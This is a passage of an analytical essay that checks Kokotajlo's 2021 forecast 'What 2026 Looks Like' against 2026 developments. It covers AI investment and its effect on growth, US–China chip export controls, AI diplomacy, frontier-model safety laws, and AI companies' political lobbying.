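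Not all of this is speculation, because some of the companies behind the boom earn enormous profits. Xinhua (November 2026), in *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth*, reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, about 93% of it from data centres, and net income of $65.3 billion. But much of Nvidia's income comes from its customers' spending on AI, and will last only as long as they can fund it.

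Large cloud companies increasingly borrow to pay for AI. *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (Reuters, November 2026) reported that the largest were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026. The Bank of England called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Financing is circular when, for example, a chipmaker invests in an AI company that uses the money to buy the chipmaker's chips. If the AI company gets into trouble, the chipmaker can lose both a customer and its investment. The Bank also thought some share prices still looked "stretched" after recent falls.

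Despite the share offerings, there was already unease about AI. The Associated Press story in ABC15's *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026) mentions investors' fears of a bubble and public anxiety that AI threatens lives and livelihoods. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier and 20% below what the company had hoped for. Landymore, citing the Wall Street Journal, attributes this largely to the poor reception of its newest model, GPT-6.2. The company was also on course to burn about 80% more cash than forecast, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). News of its missed targets set off a sell-off in technology shares on 4 December, according to the Guardian report quoted in Slashdot's *Fears Over OpenAI Missing Revenue Targets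 Prompt Tech Sell-Off* (2026).

Two months of flat revenue at one company fit Kokotajlo's picture of expectations running ahead of results better than 2024 did. But they are not a collapse, especially since the company's revenue had grown by almost 50% in the quarter before.

### Growth that is hard to see

Kokotajlo forecast that any effect of AI on GDP in 2024 would be too small to detect, and that gross world product would still not be accelerating in 2026. He compared AI to the Internet, which changed daily life without a visible jump in world economic growth. Testing these forecasts means distinguishing between spending on data centres, higher productivity, and a lasting rise in the world economy's growth rate, which are often confused.

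Building data centres adds to GDP even if the AI inside them never makes anyone more productive. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman estimates that the buildout has so far raised US GDP by about 0.3%. The effect is small for such a large boom because most of the money goes on imports, which don't count towards GDP. Adding the spending encouraged by rising share prices brings the total to about 0.6%.

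The figure for the whole world could be larger because imports don't reduce it. A chip that America buys from Taiwan counts in Taiwan's output. Capital spending on AI chips and data centres has reached almost 1% of gross world product a year. Even if all of that was new since the end of 2022, and none of it displaced other investment, it would have added only about a quarter of a percentage point to annual growth over four years. The boost would also stop once spending levelled off, because growth depends on the yearly increase in spending.

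Productivity matters more in the long run, but there is less evidence that AI has raised it. Furman calls the signs of a gain "debatable and not large". *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, February 2026) surveyed almost 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of their firms used AI, but more than 80% reported no effect on either employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7% over the following three years.

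Executives may not notice small changes, and employees may use some of the time AI saves to finish early. The survey also came before the most capable AI agents of late 2026. Still, it covers most of the period in Kokotajlo's forecast, and most firms used AI without noticing a difference in output, which is very close to what he described for 2024.

World growth has not sped up either. In January 2026 the International Monetary Fund forecast growth of 3.3% for the year, the same as its estimate for 2025 and below the 3.7% average of 2000 to 2019. The IMF said that investment in technology, including AI, had offset some of the damage from trade barriers. Growth might therefore have been lower without the AI boom. Final figures for 2026 will not be available until 2027 or later, but the kind of acceleration Kokotajlo had in mind would be hard to miss.

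The forecast of ordinary economic growth was easy on its own, since world growth rarely moves far from its usual range without a financial crisis or a pandemic. It is more impressive alongside Kokotajlo's other predictions. Many people who expected little from AI also expected little investment in it, while many who expected a great deal thought its effects would appear early in economic data. Kokotajlo correctly predicted the combination of widespread use, huge revenue and a soaring stock market with a world economy growing at its ordinary pace.

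He doesn't think such growth rates will last. In the interview with Collier, he criticised economists who treat growth above 10% a year as impossible. He argued that growth was far slower before the Industrial Revolution than after it, and that grass and rabbits show that complicated physical things can reproduce in weeks. These are reasons to think very fast growth is possible, but they are little help in predicting when it would happen.

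Collier also suggested that people with bullish forecasts underestimate how long things take in the physical world. Kokotajlo agreed about chip factories but said he had, if anything, "slightly underestimated" AI's spread through the economy. He had expected hundreds of millions of people to talk regularly to chatbots in 2026, and said the number was already in the billions. That may be too high, since many people use more than one chatbot, but OpenAI reported that ChatGPT alone had 800 million weekly users in October 2025, so a total above one billion is easy to believe.

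His other example was GDP. He recalled writing that AI would cause no GDP growth in 2026, which Furman's estimate would contradict. In the 2021 post, he claimed only that world growth would not accelerate, so he was criticizing himself for a prediction he hadn't made.

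## US–China rivalry and the response of governments and companies

Kokotajlo wrote only a few sentences about relations between the US and Chinese governments, which were riskier to forecast than ordinary growth in the world economy. In the 2024 chapter of *What 2026 looks like*, the "full-on chip battle" of export controls and tariffs barely slows hardware progress, and the Chinese government privately expects to be able to annex Taiwan sooner. By 2026 China has its own chatbots, but they are "generally less advanced", like those of Russia and the Western right.

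In the story, companies build the AI models, while governments mostly use them for propaganda or fail to regulate them. No government runs a national project to build powerful AI, and the US and Chinese governments never discuss the technology with each other.

### Was the chip battle two years late?

American measures against Chinese chips were already three years old when Kokotajlo wrote.

| Date | Step |
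|---|---|
| August 2018 | The US puts a 25% tariff on Chinese semiconductors |
| May 2019 | The US stops American companies from supplying Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, without a licence |
| May 2020 | The US extends this to foreign factories that use American equipment to make Huawei's chips |
| December 2020 | The US restricts sales to SMIC, China's largest chipmaker |
| October 2022 | The US restricts sales of advanced AI chips, and of the machines for making them, to the whole of China |
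| October 2023 | The US adds the slower chips that Nvidia had designed to stay within the 2022 limits |
| December 2024 | The US adds high-bandwidth memory; China bans exports to the US of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips |
| January 2025 | The US doubles its tariff on Chinese semiconductors to 50% |

The US export controls of October 2022 were the big escalation. Earlier controls had mostly targeted named companies, whereas these set a chip performance limit for all of China. Astral Codex Ten therefore counts Kokotajlo's forecast, which it dates to mid-2024, as an error. Collier also told Kokotajlo that his forecast put the chip battle in 2024 instead of 2022.

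"What 2026 Looks Like" accurately describes the US–China battle as of 2024 but doesn't say when it began. Kokotajlo can't have meant that export controls would start that year, since Huawei and SMIC were already under them when he wrote. His critics do have a point that the word "now" in his sentence suggests a recent change. His chapters for 2022 and 2023 also don't mention the conflict, so he missed the timing of the escalation. The forecast was fairly easy, because it continued a trend that anyone following trade policy in 2021 could see.

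### The reversals of 2025 and 2026

The trend ended in 2025. In April the Trump administration blocked sales of the H20, another chip Nvidia had made for the Chinese market, and later allowed them again, according to Kamel (2025) in *NVIDIA Reportedly Halts H20 AI Chip Production For China*. In August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of the revenue from certain Chinese sales under their licensing terms, according to CRN Asia's *Does Beijing’s Nvidia ban signal a new phase in US-China tech standoff?*

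By then Chinese regulators were telling the country's biggest technology companies to stop buying Nvidia's AI chips, according to a Financial Times report cited in Axios' *Nvidia shares fall on report of growing pushback from China* (2025). After a summit with Xi Jinping, Trump said he would also allow sales of the H200, a much more powerful chip, and in January 2026 his administration began considering licences case by case. In late February, a US official said Chinese companies had still not bought any H200s, according to The Star's *Powerful Nvidia AI chip not yet sold in China* (2026).

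Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips in the quarter ending 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the shipments had stopped, without explaining why or for how long. *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reports that Nvidia left Chinese data-centre revenue out of its next quarterly forecast. Beijing had withheld approval for about 600,000 H200s waiting to enter from Hong Kong, so American policy can't be the whole explanation.

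Kress was standing in for Jensen Huang, who had resigned days earlier after admitting to an affair with an executive linked to Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company under scrutiny over possible diversion of Nvidia chips to China. Chinese companies, barred from importing the best chips, had for years rented them in other countries' data centres. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule against this practice. Reuters' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reports that the rule restricts such rentals and requires export licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. The department had said in early 2025 that it would replace the previous administration's rules on worldwide chip sales, but did not act until the week after Huang resigned.

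Nvidia then told manufacturers to stop shipping servers containing its chips to all of those countries except Brazil. The halt may be temporary, according to *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (The Straits Times, 2026), a Reuters story based on the Financial Times. Nvidia's board reinstated Huang on 23 November.

### What the controls slowed

Kokotajlo's claim that the battle would not slow "overall hardware progress much" has held globally. Computation per dollar has even improved faster since 2023, though AI-assisted chip design, which he gave as the reason, contributed little. The controls limit who may buy the best chips but don't stop Nvidia from developing better ones. During a shortage, Nvidia can usually find another buyer for a chip it can't sell in China. The $2.4 billion of licensed sales was only about 2% of the company's revenue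 for the quarter.

The controls have done more damage inside China. Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang*, from April 2026, puts the American advantage in computing at about tenfold and the resulting lead in model capabilities at about seven months. It quotes Liang Wenfeng, head of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, as saying in 2024 that the problem was bans on advanced chips and had never been money.

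These two figures are roughly compatible. If training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms improve threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold, and a developer with a tenth of the computing power is about ten months behind. A seven-month gap would mean Chinese companies have made up some of the difference, perhaps through more efficient methods or by learning from American models. The calculation assumes that the gap in the largest training runs matches the gap in total computing power, which nobody outside the companies can confirm. Kokotajlo was right that Chinese chatbots would be less advanced, though a reader of his story might have imagined a wider gap.

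Smuggling and foreign data centres have also weakened the controls. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. Part of their evidence comes from customs records. The value of servers China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times the value Taiwan reports sending to China. China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it ships them, so a Taiwanese server sent through Malaysia counts as an import from Taiwan in China's records but not as an export to China in Taiwan's. This gap alone doesn't prove that the servers contained AI chips, because the category includes ordinary servers, which can legally be exported to China. The prices are stronger evidence, since servers arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, far more than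 ordinary ones.

Foreign data centres supply roughly 30% of the AI computing available to Chinese companies, according to an analyst quoted in *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026). Before the November rule, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, expected this capacity to grow from the equivalent of one million H100 chips at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later. After the rule came out, Tencent warned that a future model could take longer to develop, and Alibaba said it might cut its long-term data-centre target. The companies have few alternatives at home, because SMIC is running at 98% of capacity and buyers such as DeepSeek face waits of more than a year for the latest Chinese chips.

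By contrast, Mueller argues in *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder* that the controls will eventually strengthen China, because they push Chinese companies towards local suppliers and so create the rival Washington fears. There is some evidence for this. According to Huxiu's *特朗普改口或撤回支持，黄仁勋15小时拷问妥协，东南亚算力中转站彻底落幕* (2026), Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance plan to move part of their Nvidia budgets to Chinese chips, and DeepSeek has released production software for Huawei's processors. Mueller also cites the $47 billion chipmaking fund that China launched in May 2024. But China set up its first such fund in 2014, long before the controls, so it would probably have tried to replace Nvidia anyway. SMIC's full production lines also suggest that Chinese chipmakers currently lack capacity more than customers. Mueller may be right about the 2030s, but up to 2026 the controls have hurt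 China more than they have helped it.

### Taiwan and the summits

The Taiwan forecast can't be tested with public evidence, because it concerns what Chinese leaders privately believe. In the story's passage about AI persuasion, their success in assimilating Xinjiang and Hong Kong makes them more confident. Kokotajlo doesn't connect Taiwan with the chip battle, although the island makes most of the world's advanced chips.

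Public statements are a poor guide to Beijing's intentions toward Taiwan. Pei, in *(Mostly) Old Wine in a New Bottle*, examines what senior officials have said about the island and finds that Xi's "overall strategy" mostly continues his predecessors' policy. Asia Society's *How Does Beijing Read U.S. Power* says it is uncertain whether Xi privately believes that American power is in permanent decline, which would presumably affect any timetable. The best-known date is 2027, and Xi has told the armed forces to be ready to take the island by then. An order to be ready is different from a plan to attack, and Yun Sun, a China specialist writing in Foreign Affairs, finds an attack that year hard to imagine because the party holds its congress then and wants stability. An American admiral was already warning the Senate about 2027 in March 2021, so the date can't show that Beijing changed its mind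 in 2024.

The story has no talks between the two governments, but American and Chinese officials met in Geneva to discuss AI as early as May 2024. After a summit in September 2026, the US announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, September 2026). Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump spoke of agreement on "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China's account said AI should stay "always under human control" (Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, December 2026).

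None of this amounts to a treaty. The US Treasury secretary said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026) found no such agreement in the written statements. The dispute over chips has also continued despite the talks. Tang's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) notes that Washington issued its rule on foreign data centres on the day Trump left for Asia. A truce in the wider trade dispute was due to expire on 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China warns Nvidia’s Jensen Huang comeback doesn’t end ‘malicious’ risks from US* (2026). Kokotajlo's story was right about the rivalry but left out the two countries' efforts to cooperate.

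### The missing governments

In a September 2021 comment, Zach Stein-Perlman, who later ran a website that graded AI companies on safety, objected more broadly that the story left out governments. Kokotajlo replied that he expected governments to pay more attention to AI, parties to fight over it, and lawmakers to write poorly targeted rules, with no notable safety regulation by 2026. His reply is more useful for grading his predictions than the story itself, where the only regulations concern propaganda.

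Kokotajlo was clearly right that AI would get governments' attention. In early December 2026 Congress questioned Huang for about 15 hours over three days, and heads of state now discuss AI at their meetings.

The partisan fights are less clear-cut. Democratic and Republican senators both questioned Huang harshly, and a Republican's bill to restrict remote access to chips has passed the House. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ban on state AI laws. Much of the conflict has been between the White House and Congress, or between companies and their critics. It may become more partisan in 2027. *How Jensen Huang’s Nvidia return could deepen US rift over China* (2026) describes a White House that wants steady relations with Beijing and an incoming Democratic-led Congress that wants tighter chip controls.

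Kokotajlo was wrong about safety regulation. Three laws now deal directly with the most powerful models.

| Law | Models covered | Main duties | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Strictest above 10²⁵ FLOP | Assess and reduce serious risks; report incidents | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Above 10²⁶ FLOP | Publish a safety plan and follow it; report incidents; protect whistleblowers | Since January 2026 |
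| New York's RAISE Act | Largest developers' frontier models | Publish a safety plan; report incidents within 72 hours | From January 2027 |

The largest training run in Kokotajlo's 2024 chapter would fall under the strictest European duties but outside California's law. The EU also has the most serious enforcement powers. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (August 2026) reports that the European Commission can evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic.

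The Commission's power to take a model off the European market is notable even before anyone uses it. A defender of Kokotajlo could argue that a law is "notable" only if it has changed what companies build. The American state laws mainly require developers to disclose and follow their own plans, and the Commission has had its powers for only four months.

His forecast fits federal policy much better. In 2023, President Biden ordered developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, and Trump revoked the order in January 2025. That December, Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. According to Transformer, the White House has also pressed legislators in Missouri, Tennessee and Nebraska over AI safety bills. Congress resembles the gridlocked American government in the story, but the executive branch has been active, often to prevent regulation.

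The forecast that rules would be badly aimed has some support, though this is partly a matter of opinion. The first draft of the EU's law, from April 2021, regulated AI according to its use, for example in hiring, and contained almost nothing on general-purpose models. Lawmakers added rules for those after ChatGPT appeared. The original rules for high-risk uses have since been delayed to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026). For four years, American chip controls similarly restricted where chips could go but left Chinese companies free to rent them abroad. Nanos and colleagues point out that even after the November rule, Chinese companies may legally build data centres in the United States and use them from China.

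### What companies asked for

In the story's 2026 chapter, some technology CEOs try to stop their AIs from saying things that could encourage higher taxes or heavier regulation. Many of their employees object, and the CEOs succeed in some cases and fail in others.

There is no public evidence that companies have used chatbots to steer users' politics. In the interview with Collier, Kokotajlo said that no whistleblower had reported it and that companies were probably hedging between the political factions. He also noted that a competent attempt would be hard to see from outside, so the lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring.

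Companies found it simpler to pay openly for political influence. Leading the Future, a political fundraising group that opposes strict AI rules, had claimed $140 million across its network by April 2026, although official filings showed only $75 million. Its backers include OpenAI's Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. A rival network that favours safety rules reported $6.3 million in new funding, some of it from safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. Kokotajlo was right that executives and employees would end up on opposite sides, but they are fighting over elections and legislation instead of what chatbots say.

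The companies also disagree with one another. OpenAI backed an Illinois bill that would have limited developers' legal liability in return for transparency, and Anthropic opposed it. Trade groups that had resisted transparency laws began lobbying for a federal one. Huang lobbied for chip sales to China for months before the administration relaxed its policy on the H200. His lobbying probably affected the chip battle more than anything chatbots could have told their users.

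The clearest departure from the story came from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whose *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) called for legislation requiring risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators inside AI companies. The government could block risky training, and developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. In September, Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had backed his earlier call for a slowdown.

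According to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an established company was seeking rules to protect it from competitors. The suspicion is reasonable, since rich companies can afford compliance more easily than new ones. But it doesn't explain the waiting period well, because a delay before using a much stronger model hurts whoever has that model first the most. Whatever the motive for the plan, no chief executive in Kokotajlo's story asks for "burdensome regulation" of his own company.

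### Do trend lines fail at politics?

Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, checks the 2021 post claim by claim and finds that its technical forecasts held up but most of the others did not. Nardo uses the post to argue that forecasters like Kokotajlo did well because they took trends in AI capabilities seriously, but that politics, geopolitics and culture, which have no smooth trends to extrapolate, will increasingly determine what happens.

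Nardo's examples are weaker than the argument. All four misses on the list come from Kokotajlo's expectation that AI would transform propaganda and censorship, so they are closer to one mistake than four, and none concerns relations between states. Nardo's one example about China comes from *AI 2027*, which had Beijing centralising the country's AI companies and computing by mid-2026, whereas DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete independently. The 2021 story has no state-led project, so on this point it is closer to the real 2026 than its sequel is, although Kokotajlo deserves little credit for not predicting one.

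Nardo also omits a geopolitical forecast that came true (the chip battle) and some large technical misses. For example, Kokotajlo badly underestimated algorithmic progress even though he had a trend line for it.

Nardo also argues that *AI 2027* is less precise than the 2021 post, despite a larger team and a shorter horizon, because politics now matters more. A simpler explanation is that *AI 2027* gives ranges and probabilities, which Kokotajlo left out in 2021, and stating uncertainty makes a forecast look less precise.

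Nardo is more convincing about turning points. Controls did tighten steadily from 2018 to 2024, and a forecaster who extended that trend would have expected still tighter ones in 2025, but would not have predicted from it that Washington would license chip sales in return for 15% of the revenue, or that Beijing would then tell its companies not to buy the chips.
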